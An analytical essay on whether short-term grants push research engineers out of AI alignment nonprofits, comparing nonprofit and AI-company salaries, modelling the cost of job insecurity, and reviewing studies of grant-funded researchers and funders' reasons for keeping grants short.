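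The two-year funding proposed in the essay would be subject to reviews after six and twelve months. The essay's example is Focused Research Organizations, which have up to five years of secured funding for one scientific problem and ways to catch projects that aren't working. According to the essay, foundations already give their own senior staff security and good pay, with senior program officers at Open Philanthropy earning $250,000 to $400,000.

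If the essay is right, short grants do some of their harm by deterring engineers from joining nonprofits at all. Records of people who left nonprofits would miss an engineer who stayed at Google because a nonprofit had only nine months of money. The essay also suggests that such people would give up pay before security. Most of the outstanding mid-career people its author had dealt with were content, up to a point, to earn less for work they believed in.

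Accounts like these leave out a lot of people. Engineers who are happy with one-year grants have little reason to join a thread about longer ones, and those who moved to a company and stopped reading the forum won't reply. Someone who left mainly for the money may prefer not to say so in public. Austin, a commenter who doubted Carey's proposal, wrote that grantees will naturally say they would prefer three years of money to one.

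### What nonprofits and AI companies pay

Job adverts are better evidence on pay, although they give ranges rather than actual earnings. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, are at the lower end. FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* advert covers more junior people than the one described earlier. The Center for AI Safety's figures come from its own *Research Engineer* advert and, for a senior post in 2026, from the job site Jobera.

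Other nonprofits pay far more. Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, advertised for engineers around January 2025 in *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*. METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are, had two adverts in 2026, *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and the more engineering-heavy *Member of Technical Staff*. The 80,000 Hours job board page *Redwood Research* lists Redwood's salaries, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists Resolution's.

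The table's company postings are Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, as it stood in April 2026, and OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, from August 2026. The OpenAI job is in automating AI research, not alignment work, but it calls for similar skills.

| Employer | Post | Advertised base salary |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Research engineer | $100,000–190,000 |
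| Center for AI Safety | Research engineer | $140,000–200,000 |
| FAR.AI | Senior research engineer | $150,000–250,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Senior research engineer | $170,000–230,000 |
| Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | $250,000–500,000 |
| METR | Researcher | $250,000–450,000 |
| METR | Evaluation staff | $286,000–503,000 |
| Redwood | Empirical researcher | $350,000–850,000 |
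| Resolution | Research engineer, in person | $236,000–930,000 |
| OpenAI | Research engineer | $295,000–445,000, plus equity |
| Anthropic | Alignment research engineer | $350,000–500,000, plus equity |

Alignment nonprofits therefore do not all pay badly. The highest salary FAR.AI advertises for a senior engineer is $45,000 below the lowest that OpenAI advertises, but METR's ranges overlap with both companies', and Redwood's goes well above them. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and matching retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary. Redwood offers its IT administrator $250,000 to $300,000, which is more than almost any senior engineer at FAR.AI could expect.

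Pay also depends on location. Resolution pays its most junior engineers $236,000 in person but $141,000 remotely. At Apollo Research, a safety lab, an engineer who attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses can earn $182,000 to $238,000 in San Francisco or £122,000 to £160,000 in London, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Red Team Engineer*.

Company salaries can also rise quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised the same alignment post at $315,000 to $340,000. By April, the top of the range had risen 47%. A nonprofit that fixed its salary budget in January for a two-year grant would have fallen behind within months. A longer grant could make this worse unless the budget allowed for raises.

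Base salary also leaves out equity, which is probably the largest difference. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* says that nearly all AI company staff, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive a substantial part of their pay in equity. OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* also offers performance bonuses. The mid-career essay says that bonuses and equity are often worth more than salary for exceptional people.

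The essay suggests that people will accept a salary cut of at most about 50% to work for a mission they believe in. The table below applies this limit to the midpoints of three ranges, then adds Anthropic's equity, assumed to be worth as much as its salary.

| Move from Anthropic ($425,000) to | Cut in salary | Cut including equity |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, senior engineer ($200,000) | 53% | 76% |
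| METR, evaluation staff ($394,500) | 7% | 54% |

On salary alone, METR is easily within the essay's limit and FAR.AI is just outside it. With equity, both are outside. (The essay's limit refers to salary, so the second column is a harsher test than its author proposed.)

No nonprofit could match the largest industry offers. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, on Schneier on Security, mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. But that researcher had co-founded a start-up, and few research engineers will get such an offer.

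### How much does the insecurity cost?

Suppose an engineer earning $200,000 has a 10% chance each year of losing a nonprofit job, but would have only a 5% chance at a company. After losing the job, the engineer spends three months looking for another, without pay. These numbers are invented, but they give an idea of the scale. The extra risk costs

(0.10 − 0.05) × 3/12 = 1.25% of salary,

or $2,500 a year. If the company would pay $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range, the pay gap is $150,000. That is sixty times the cost of the insecurity, before any equity.

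The result doesn't depend much on the 10%. Even if the nonprofit job were certain to end every year, the extra cost would be 95% of $50,000, or $47,500, which is less than a third of the pay gap.

But the engineers who already work at FAR.AI have accepted the pay gap, presumably because they value the work, so the effect of any further change depends on how close they are to leaving. Suppose there are 100 such engineers, and each values staying at $0 to $200,000 a year more than their best company offer, with the values spread evenly over that range. If job insecurity made staying worth $2,500 a year less, about one of them would leave. If companies raised their pay by another $50,000 a year, 25 would leave. On these assumptions, pay still matters much more than insecurity.

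### When losing the job is worse than three months without pay

The $2,500 figure applies to an engineer who has savings, can stay in the country and soon finds an equally good job. The next table keeps the five extra percentage points of risk but changes what happens after the job ends.

| After the job ends | Loss | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal job after three months | $50,000 | $2,500 |
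| Same, but with dependants and few savings, so each lost dollar counts double | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Same as the first row, plus an abandoned project the engineer values at $100,000 | $150,000 | $7,500 |
| Equal job after nine months | $150,000 | $7,500 |
| Three unpaid months, a $20,000 move abroad, and $100,000 less pay for three years | $370,000 | $18,500 |

An average loss understates how much the risk matters to someone with children and a mortgage. A 5% chance each year of losing $50,000 costs $2,500 a year on average, but a person who suffers the loss has to cover all $50,000 at once. Similarly, Carey wrote that people value job security more as they get older, especially if they want to raise children.

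How long the search takes probably depends on seniority. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026. A junior engineer who lost a job that year would be competing with many of them and could plausibly go nine months without work. Someone who can run a large computing cluster would probably find a job faster. The junior engineer might end up in industry because no nonprofit had a vacancy, in which case the lost grant would be the cause of the move.

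Losing a job is riskiest for engineers on work visas. The H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, requires a sponsoring employer. After losing a job, its holder generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, switch to another status or leave the country, so a three-month job search is too long.

Visas can also keep people at nonprofits. Most companies can only get new H-1B visas under a yearly cap, with a lottery when too many apply. METR tells applicants it can probably sponsor a cap-exempt visa. An engineer who has only had an exempt visa usually has to go through the lottery before moving to a company. Losing a grant is riskier for that engineer than for an American colleague, but moving to industry is also harder. FAR.AI sponsors visas for staff in Berkeley. Anthropic also sponsors visas, though it warns that it can't do so for every role and candidate.

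The extra risk may also be much larger than five percentage points when an employer is running out of money. Apart Research had only weeks of funding left when it made its public appeal in 2025. An engineer in that position might see a 50% chance of losing the job, compared with 5% at a company. If losing it meant three months without pay, the extra expected cost would be $22,500, far below the $150,000 pay gap. For the engineer who would have to leave the country, it would be 45% of $370,000, or $166,500, which is more than the pay gap.

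So insecurity probably matters most to certain people at certain times, especially foreign staff when a renewal is in doubt. Asking engineers how secure they feel in an average month could easily miss this.

### Influence, colleagues and computing

People also move to AI companies for reasons that neither a higher salary nor a longer grant would remove. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) gave an unusually complete account of his own decision, though he was not an engineer and did not live on short grants. He had worked for the funder itself since 2019, studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

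Carlsmith wanted to help decide what character and values Anthropic should give Claude. He thought this might be the most useful work he could do, and that he was especially suited to it. After years of writing about frontier AI from a distance, he also wanted to see how a company develops it and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. He expected to learn a lot even if he didn't stay.

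He listed neither pay nor job security among his reasons. He described money as a danger, because a large salary or equity could make him less willing to support something that would hurt the company. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose their value. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe.

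Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, and accepted that he was adding to the problem. He was concerned about his freedom to write too, and agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. FAR.AI's advert presents research freedom as an advantage of being a nonprofit, and for some engineers that freedom might make up for part of the pay gap.

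Evan Hubinger gave a similar reason for leaving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, in January 2023 after three years as a research fellow. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, he wrote that he had nothing against his old employer, but that things were heating up and he wanted to be closer to the action. He had already made the opposite move once, having worked at OpenAI before joining the nonprofit.

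In *Career Update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described choosing between Anthropic, a university post and founding a security nonprofit. Several funders were interested in the nonprofit, and he had worked out much of the logistics. He chose Anthropic in 2025 but planned to stay for only a year, because he thought any longer commitment was unrealistic when the future was changing so fast. For the same reason, a five-year grant would have suited him poorly.

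Public farewells like these probably understate how much pay and job insecurity influenced the decision to leave. Few people announce that they are leaving for the money. Someone on good terms with a nonprofit also has a reason not to mention its shaky funding, since doing so could frighten other staff and donors. All three men were also prominent researchers with several options, so their cases are a poor guide to why an engineer two years out of university would leave.

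Computing power and access to models may matter more to engineers than to people like Carlsmith, because engineers run the experiments. FAR.AI promises research at a scale universities can't manage, and its infrastructure engineers help colleagues train the largest open-weight models. It also red-teams new commercial models before and after release. Anthropic's alignment engineers assess the company's models before release, and their findings can inform its safety policy. A bigger grant would buy FAR.AI more GPUs, but an engineer who wants to change how Anthropic trains Claude would still have to work at Anthropic or persuade someone who does.

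Engineers also leave employers that don't depend on grants. In a study of tech careers reported by Fortune (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Some of this may reflect how fast Anthropic was hiring. But OpenAI and DeepMind also pay well, so a nonprofit that solved its funding problems would probably still lose some engineers.

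A few people leave industry instead. *Reflections on AISI* is by someone who left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and called it his favourite job so far. He then decided to move back to California for family reasons and start an alignment nonprofit.

### Industry jobs end too

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, months after offering a few researchers enormous sums to join. A research engineer who left a nonprofit for Meta that summer seeking job security could have been out of work by the autumn.

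People also leave well-funded companies by choice. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how a researcher named Weng left Thinking Machines, an AI start-up she had co-founded. She explained that the role had been bad for her health and that she was looking for a job with a narrower scope. Within days, there were reports that she was going back to OpenAI. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. When a founder leaves, the engineers who stay may get a new manager or lose their project, even if the company has plenty of money.

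Losing a company job also costs more, because the pay is higher. A company engineer earning $350,000, with a 5% annual risk of losing the job and a three-month search for a new one, loses an average of $4,375 a year. The nonprofit engineer earning $200,000, with twice the risk and the same search time, loses $5,000. These losses are almost equal, and the company engineer may also lose unvested shares.

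But the company engineer can save much more. Before tax, one year's difference in pay would cover nine months of the nonprofit salary. Even an engineer who cares only about security might therefore move to the company for its pay.

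## What do studies of other grant-funded researchers show?

The best evidence on how late grants affect staff comes from health research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, supports many university labs through the R01, a grant for one research project. A lab can apply to renew its R01, but the new money sometimes arrives after the old money has run out. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) traces what happened to the people those grants paid.

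The study covered about 4,200 people in 600 labs, or seven per lab, using data from 2005 to 2018. Each lab had only one R01. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* reports no known earlier paper that looked in detail at what happens to such staff, so there is little to check the results against.

### How the R01 study works

University payment records show whom each grant paid. Tham and colleagues linked them to tax and earnings records, which show whether those people later had a job in the United States and how much they earned. They counted a lab as interrupted if its funding lapsed for more than 30 days, and compared staff at interrupted labs with staff at labs whose funding continued.

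The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Comparing the groups only after the gap would be misleading, because they may have differed all along. In an invented example, average pay rises from $50,000 before the renewal date to $52,000 after it for staff at interrupted labs, and from $54,000 to $62,000 for staff at the other labs. The first group gains $2,000 and the second gains $8,000, so the estimated effect of the interruption is a loss of $6,000. The $4,000 difference in starting pay does not affect the estimate.

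The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if all the grants had arrived on time, which could be wrong. A lab whose experiments had stopped working might need two attempts to win its renewal, and its best people might already be looking for other jobs. The estimated effect of the gap would then include some departures that would have happened anyway.

### What happened to the staff

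An interruption in grant funding raised the probability of being without a US job by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies an increase from about 7.5% to 10.5%. In labs of seven people, that is one extra person without a US job for roughly every five labs whose funding was interrupted.

Someone who disappears from US earnings records may be unemployed, caring for a child or working in another country. Tham and colleagues used the 2020 census and publication records to tell these cases apart. About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of an interruption seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The effects were larger for graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD).

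People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. The gap was largest among trainees and other staff who were not professors. The other staff include a lab's technical workers, who are the closest match to research engineers. Professors, who usually have a university salary to fall back on, did better.

So a funding gap of just over a month can do lasting damage to the careers of people who had no part in the renewal decision. But funding delays accounted for only about 5% of the cases in the data in which someone was not working in the United States.

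Tham and colleagues found no lasting rise in moves to industry among lab staff whose funding lapsed. This result is the most directly relevant to the claim about alignment engineers, and it counts against that claim. The staff were more likely to leave the country or end up in worse-paid work than to settle in a company.

The labour market for health researchers has changed since 2018, too. *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), by the US think tank ITIF, reports that the NIH awarded 12,588 grants in 2025, compared with an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade. R01 awards fell by 24%. A lab worker who lost a job in 2025 would probably have found it harder to get another university job than the people in the study did.

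### A late grant is different from a short one

The study measures the effect of a gap between grants, not the effect of a short grant. Grants ended in both groups, but in the comparison group the next grant arrived on time, as it does at a nonprofit whose funder reliably renews every year. The results therefore can't show that such a nonprofit would keep more engineers if its grants lasted three years.

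The NIH can award an R01 for up to five years at a time, longer than any term stated in the alignment records above. Staff can evidently suffer from a late renewal even after several years of secure funding.

Shorter grants create more opportunities for a renewal to be late. Suppose one renewal in ten is late, and each late one has the effect that Tham and colleagues found. Over five years, an engineer on one-year grants can expect 0.4 late renewals out of four, which adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of dropping out of US work. An engineer on three-year grants has only one renewal, which adds 0.3 points. On these assumptions, moving from one-year to three-year grants would keep about one more person in a hundred in US work. Keeping one-year grants but renewing them all on time would help slightly more.

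This calculation leaves out people who leave because they fear a gap. If a tenth of the staff in every lab quit six months before the grant ended, whether or not the renewal later came through, both groups would lose the same share of people and difference-in-differences would show no effect. If short grants drive people out mainly through this fear, even a very good study of late renewals would miss most of the effect.

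### Would professors give up money for a longer grant?

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) found that American professors would not give up a good deal of money for longer grants. This suggests that short grants do not do serious harm, since people who were seriously harmed by them should be willing to make that trade.

One study emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 universities and used 4,175 responses. It asked each professor to imagine an anonymous donor offering a choice of two grants. The first gave a stated amount, from $100,000 to $2 million, over two to five years. The second lasted six to ten years, and the professor had to name the amount that would make the two grants equally attractive.

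On average, the first grant was worth $782,000 over three and a half years. The professors were willing to accept $607,000 if they had eight years to spend it. They would give up $175,000 for four and a half more years, or about $39,000 for each extra year.

The first extra year is worth more than later ones. To estimate its value, Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant is proportional to

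A^γ × D^(1−γ),

where A is the amount, D is the number of years and γ (gamma) is the weight that professors put on money, between 0 and 1. The responses give a γ of about 0.77. If a grant of $782,000 is extended from 3.5 to 4.5 years, the amount that keeps its value the same is

$782,000 × (3.5/4.5)^(0.23/0.77) ≈ $725,000.

The average professor would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for one more year. Excluding the tenth of respondents most willing to trade money for time lowers the average to about $34,000.

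The extra years in the experiment came with no extra money, so the result isn't strong evidence that grant length matters little. Professors were choosing how long they could take to spend a fixed sum, which is quite different from what nonprofits usually mean when they ask for multi-year grants.

The engineer on $200,000 costs a nonprofit $400,000 a year, so a two-year grant of $800,000 pays for the job in full. If the nonprofit made the professors' average trade-off, it would be willing to give up about $92,000 to extend the grant to three years. That would leave $708,000, enough to employ the engineer for 21 months instead of 24, even though the grant would last a year longer.

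The nonprofit wants $1.2 million over three years, and in practice longer grants do tend to be larger. In data on 222,041 grants to these universities, Myers and Tham found that each extra year came with about $500,000 more in total. Their experiment deliberately separates grant length from total funding, so it tests the value of flexibility well but the value of promised income poorly.

In 2015, the NIH introduced a type of grant that lasted about 30% longer than usual but reduced total funding by an estimated 10–20%. Some researchers welcomed the stability, but others feared the cuts were so deep that "people might have to be laid off".

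### The people who answered are not the people at risk

Professors also have much more job security than their staff. In the sample, 59% had tenure, and grants and other temporary funding covered only about 16% of the average salary. If a professor has to close a project because a grant ends, the engineer working on it may have to find another job.

Myers and Tham mention in a footnote that professors often said a longer grant would let them offer staff and students longer contracts, formally or informally. They don't estimate this benefit separately. They also didn't ask programmers, though a professor who cares about the lab's programmer may have allowed for the benefit when naming an amount.

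The differences between professors partly support this objection. Professors who disliked risk or found it harder to raise money elsewhere put more weight on grant length. Both descriptions probably fit a small alignment nonprofit better than a well-known medical school. However, professors who relied more on grants for their own salaries cared more about grant size. They may want the grant to be large enough to cover their pay.

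In a separate experiment, Myers and Tham asked the same professors what they would do differently if they received a grant of random size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take on risky projects, but had no such effect on those without tenure. A longer grant may therefore encourage risk-taking more in people whose jobs are already secure. Longer grants also led professors to give speed less priority. Grant length made no clear difference to how they would divide the money among their own salary, other people's salaries, equipment and other expenses.

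All of these answers were hypothetical, and only 3.3% of the professors who received an email completed the survey. Respondents were similar to non-respondents in grants and publications, and their reported salaries mostly matched public records. The two groups may still have differed in how they felt about their funding.

### Research software engineers

Research software engineers write and maintain the programs that other researchers use, in fields from astronomy to medicine. Their jobs are the closest widely surveyed equivalent to engineering at an alignment nonprofit. The figures below come from a 2022 survey. The Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that supports research software, presents the results by country in *Current employment*.

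| Country | Answers | On fixed-term contracts | Permanent but paid from project funds | Share of project-funded engineers who are permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 154 | 19% | 38% | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 163 | 31% | 28% | 53% |
| Netherlands | 65 | 38% | 9% | 32% |
| Germany | 239 | 69% | 3% | 6% |
| All countries | 939 | 43% | 17% | 38% |

The last column shows that three quarters of the Americans have permanent contracts and almost none of the Germans do, although temporary money pays for all of their jobs. A grant with an end date therefore doesn't force an employer to offer a fixed-term contract. National law and university practice seem to matter at least as much as the grant's end date.

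The share of project-funded engineers in the UK survey who had permanent jobs also rose quickly, from about 36% in 2018 to 53% in 2022. Different people may have answered each year, so some of the rise could be chance, but one this large suggests that at least some universities found ways to offer permanent jobs without waiting for funders to lengthen their grants.

FAR.AI offers its American engineers something close to a permanent contract paid from project funds. The survey doesn't show how many people with such contracts lost their jobs when a project ended.

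Engineers who gave an expected length for their current post reported a median of two years in the United States, just under three in the UK and three in Germany. These medians are close to the usual lengths of alignment grants, but only 21 Americans and 38 Britons answered.

The Software Sustainability Institute says in an undated post that about 37% of British research software engineers and 33% of academics have fixed-term contracts. A British engineer who moved from software to an ordinary research post would therefore gain very little security.

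A survey of 56 employees at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a large, permanent research centre in Switzerland, found that people on temporary contracts, such as PhD students, did a large share of the software development (Paul Scherrer Institute, 2025). Permanent staff had more experience but generally spent less time on development. If alignment groups work the same way, the people most likely to leave may also be the ones who know the current code best.

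### Why do these engineers think about leaving?

The international survey asked engineers how often they considered leaving, whether they would accept another job at the same pay, and how easily they could find an equivalent one. It also asked about recognition and promotion. According to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Job satisfaction*, engineers gave clearly negative answers only to the questions about career progression.

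A research software engineer may not know what job comes next, even if they know how a postdoc becomes a professor. *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, which covers the United States, similarly argues that the lack of clear career incentives for building and maintaining good software has made research software development unsustainable.

This suggests that a nonprofit could fund its engineers for five years and still lose some of them because it had no senior post for them to move into. But the satisfaction questions didn't ask whether people wanted to leave because their contract or grant was ending, so the answers are very weak evidence that job insecurity isn't a problem, even though they are good evidence that career progression is.

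The survey's respondents also aren't a random sample, because anyone who develops research software can take part. Someone who left for a technology company three years ago is unlikely to see the invitation. Only 39 respondents worked for nonprofit organisations. The 2022 shares may be out of date. *RSE Survey Data Release* (Donnay, 2026) announced a newer dataset with more than 950 responses from 55 countries, which anyone can download.

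### Putting a price on a permanent contract

Economists can measure how much people value job security with a choice experiment. They show people pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in pay, contract and other features, and ask which they would take. If people are evenly split between a permanent job at $90,000 and an otherwise identical one-year job at $100,000, the typical person would give up about a tenth of the higher salary for permanence.

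If alignment engineers felt the same way, a permanent contract would be worth about $20,000 a year to someone earning $200,000. That is eight times the $2,500 estimated above from expected lost income alone, because it would also include worry and the difficulty of planning a family or a mortgage. It would still be less than a seventh of the $150,000 difference between that salary and the bottom of Anthropic's range. For security to make up the whole difference, the engineer would have to value it at 43% of the Anthropic salary.

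Engineers in the United States may not be choosing between a permanent and a fixed-term contract, since nonprofit and company jobs there are usually both at will. They have to guess how long each employer's money will last. An estimate of what people would pay for a permanent contract is more relevant at Oxford, where the job advert gives an end date.

### Engineers have better alternatives than lab staff

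Most research software engineers are paid much less than alignment engineers. In the 2022 survey, about 59% of Americans who answered the salary question earned less than $110,000, which is near the bottom of FAR.AI's range for its more junior engineers.

Alignment engineers have better job options than lab technicians, so they are less likely to spend a long time without work after a layoff. The 3-point rise in people without US jobs after a funding gap is therefore probably too high for this group. They are also much more likely to have an offer from an AI company, so the R01 study's finding on industry is the one that applies least well to them.

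The 20% fall in earnings may not apply to alignment engineers either. An engineer who moves from FAR.AI to Anthropic because a grant is late will probably earn more. The nonprofit would bear the loss, including the research it had to abandon.

Junior engineers are an exception because they have fewer offers and look more like the trainees whom interruptions hurt most in the R01 study. Foreign staff on work visas may be another, since many of the people who dropped out of US work seem to have left the country. However, some of those who left may have been Americans or had good jobs waiting abroad.

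The employer's other income also matters. The 3-point estimate applies to labs with a single R01. Apart Research was in a similar position in 2025, but FAR.AI has several funders and overlapping grants, so an engineer there is less likely to lose their job because of one late payment.

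## Why do funders keep grants short?

Funders mostly accept that long grants are good for nonprofits. In 2020 the Center for Effective Philanthropy found that leaders of US foundations considered multi-year core support important, yet few of their grantees received it. Few of those foundations fund work on AI, but alignment funders have similar reasons to be cautious about long grants, as well as some additional ones.

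### What a funder gains

A short grant lets the funder look at results before paying for more work. Suppose a funder supports ten alignment teams at $1 million a year each, and after a year two of them clearly aren't making progress. With one-year grants, it can offer their funding to two other teams, but with three-year grants paid up front, it has already given them $4 million for the remaining two years. Austin argued similarly in RyanCarey's thread that a funder that gives a senior person $300,000 for three years can't spend the money on a better newcomer in years two and three.

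Austin also thought that the employers that offer the most job security, such as governments and big technology companies, get the least done per person. S.E. Montgomery asked for evidence and linked to research suggesting that insecurity harms people's productivity and health. Austin's examples are weak evidence because a government department differs from a small nonprofit in many ways besides job security.

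The field also changes quickly. Aaron Scher pointed out in the same thread that people who must apply every year can propose something new about as easily as more of the same, while people with three years of funding will tend to continue their existing work. Scher had noticed this personally, but still thought longer grants were probably better overall.

In *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, Levine (2019) explained that Open Philanthropy generally aimed to commit more than one year of funding up front for work that would take several years. It gave five years of funding to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new policy research centre, partly so that the centre could recruit key people. But a small organisation may learn a lot, change direction or find other funders within a few years, so Levine thought two or three years of funding would often be enough to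 help it plan. Most of the terms stated in Open Philanthropy's alignment grants fall in that range.

Smaller funders may not know what they can afford in two years. According to Austin, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund raise money to give away over the next year, and their donors complain if they hold on to it. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* explains that the fund was unsure enough about its future income to take a temporary measure affecting roughly the bottom 40% of grants. James Herbert reported that a programme for effective altruism community groups briefly allowed two-year renewals, then scrapped them because funding was uncertain.

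Long grants can also use up a budget faster if the funder books the full amount in the first year. The Hewlett Foundation did this with its $500 million grant to ClimateWorks, which it paid over five years, according to *Letter from President Larry Kramer*. Suppose a funder with $30 million a year keeps its accounts this way and supports 30 teams at $1 million a year each. If it moved every team to a three-year grant at once, it could afford only ten teams in the first year. It could stagger the change by giving ten teams three years of funding, ten teams two years and ten teams one year, but that would cost $60 million in the first year, twice its budget. After that, ten teams would come up for renewal each year at a cost of $30 million, and all 30 would stay funded. Coefficient, whose budget is growing fast, could cover that one extra year's budget much more easily than a fund that has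 to raise its money every year.

A funder might still accept this drawback if longer grants made the research much better. Myers and Tham found little sign of that in their survey of American professors. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% shifted the chance that a professor would choose a particular strategy, such as riskier projects, by only 1–2 percentage points. But most of those professors had tenure, and the survey didn't cover whether their engineers would stay.

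For people early in a career, a short grant may suit both sides. Someone just out of university can use a year to find out whether they like research engineering, and the funder can find out whether they are good at it. Carey agreed that one-year grants are fine for such people, who change projects more often and on average need less job security. (A junior engineer whose visa depends on the job might disagree.)

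### Carey's case for two to five years

In about August 2023, Carey thought grants to people and organisations with a good record should last two to five years. The Long-Term Future Fund was then asking established organisations to apply no more than once a year, and Carey's impression was that even very capable individuals usually got grants of about 12 months.

Longer grants would save applicants and funders time and let people plan further ahead, but Carey considered job security the biggest benefit. Carey argued that security could be cheaper to provide than better salaries and offices. Some people had applied every year and never been turned down, and would probably return any money they didn't need. A funder that is going to renew anyway gives up the chance to change its mind by making a three-year grant, but it spends no more than it would on three one-year grants. Carey suspected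 that grantmakers overlook this because their own jobs are close to permanent.

One commenter noted that people on one-year grants need something to show after about six months because funding decisions are slow. Michael Dickens said funders usually took three to six months to decide. Linch, from the Long-Term Future Fund, put the fund's median decision time at about four weeks but admitted that some applicants waited far longer.

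Another commenter preferred closer relationships between funders and grantees over grants of three years or more. If the funder makes clear that money will continue unless something goes badly wrong, the grantee gets most of the benefit of a long grant. But a grantee of Open Philanthropy replied that few grantees they knew of could tell what would earn them more funding, or when they would get a decision.

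Oliver Habryka, while helping to run a different grant round, offered to tell applicants their chance of being funded, which was over 95% for some. A director with that information could reasonably tell an engineer to stay, and sharing it would require almost nothing from the funder.

### Plenty of money, too few grantmakers

By 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient, was short of staff rather than money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of its AI grantmaking teams, said in May that Coefficient expected to move about $1 billion for AI that year. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

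The blogger Scott Alexander asked why, in that case, good organisations were still short of money. Muehlhauser gave several reasons. Some organisations wanted a wider range of funders, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Others had found new uses for money soon after their last grant, and Coefficient couldn't look into such claims every few months. The rest were waiting for renewal or expansion, and staff wouldn't get to them soon. He didn't say how many were waiting or whether any had run out of money. But an engineer could evidently risk losing a job even at a nonprofit whose main funder thinks it is doing well.

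Other grantmakers also report staff shortages. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. While working at Coefficient, he regularly saw promising proposals rejected or delayed for lack of staff. Jake Mendel, of Coefficient's technical team, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that much of what the team wasn't doing was due to a lack of capacity or expertise. Earlier, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had written in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that a fund run by part-timers couldn't handle its applications.

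Several commenters doubted that more grantmakers were the answer. Marcus Abramovitch divided roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people each, which he didn't consider a heavy load. Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly. Over 1,500 people had applied for the jobs Muehlhauser had advertised, according to a rejection email another commenter later posted. Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient has a high bar and that managers' time is scarce too. The shortage therefore results partly from Coefficient's own standards.

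The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes more grants per employee than Coefficient. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants in 2025 and has about 70 staff on such work, or roughly three grants each, while the Fund made 89 with eight staff, or eleven each. But the Fund also brings in temporary evaluators and mainly responds to applications, whereas Coefficient spends much of its time planning new organisations and finding people to found them.

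Coefficient Giving has since sped up. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from about September 2026, it reported that it had shortened its investigations and that a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Staff time was still the main limit.

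The same update shows that Coefficient still recommends multi-year grants despite being short of staff, at least for the groups it favours. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, about twice what Stan reported, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

### Would longer grants shorten the queue?

A three-year grant comes up for renewal less often than a two-year grant, so longer grants ought to free some staff time. In *Rethinking Annual Grants*, Exponent Philanthropy makes this argument for foundations in general, pointing out that each grant cycle means another round of applications, reviews, agreements and reports.

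Abramovitch assumed that many renewals need little more than a signature. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker called cb answered that some are very quick, but that staff choose to spend longer on others because they can improve the grantee's plans, encourage it to expand or help it make an important hire. Coefficient Giving can skip the first stage of its process when a renewal isn't much larger than the last grant. Open Philanthropy earlier described investigations of a week or less for organisations it knew well.

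Suppose a team of grantmakers looks after 100 nonprofits. At renewal, half of them need 20 hours of staff time and half need 100. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Hours a year with two-year grants | Hours a year with three-year grants | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick renewals | 500 | 333 | 167 |
| Slow renewals | 2,500 | 1,667 | 833 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The team saves 1,000 hours a year, a bit more than half a full-time job. But most of that saving comes from the slow renewals, where cb thinks the time is well spent. If staff gave those nonprofits the same advice between renewals instead, the team would save only 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work.

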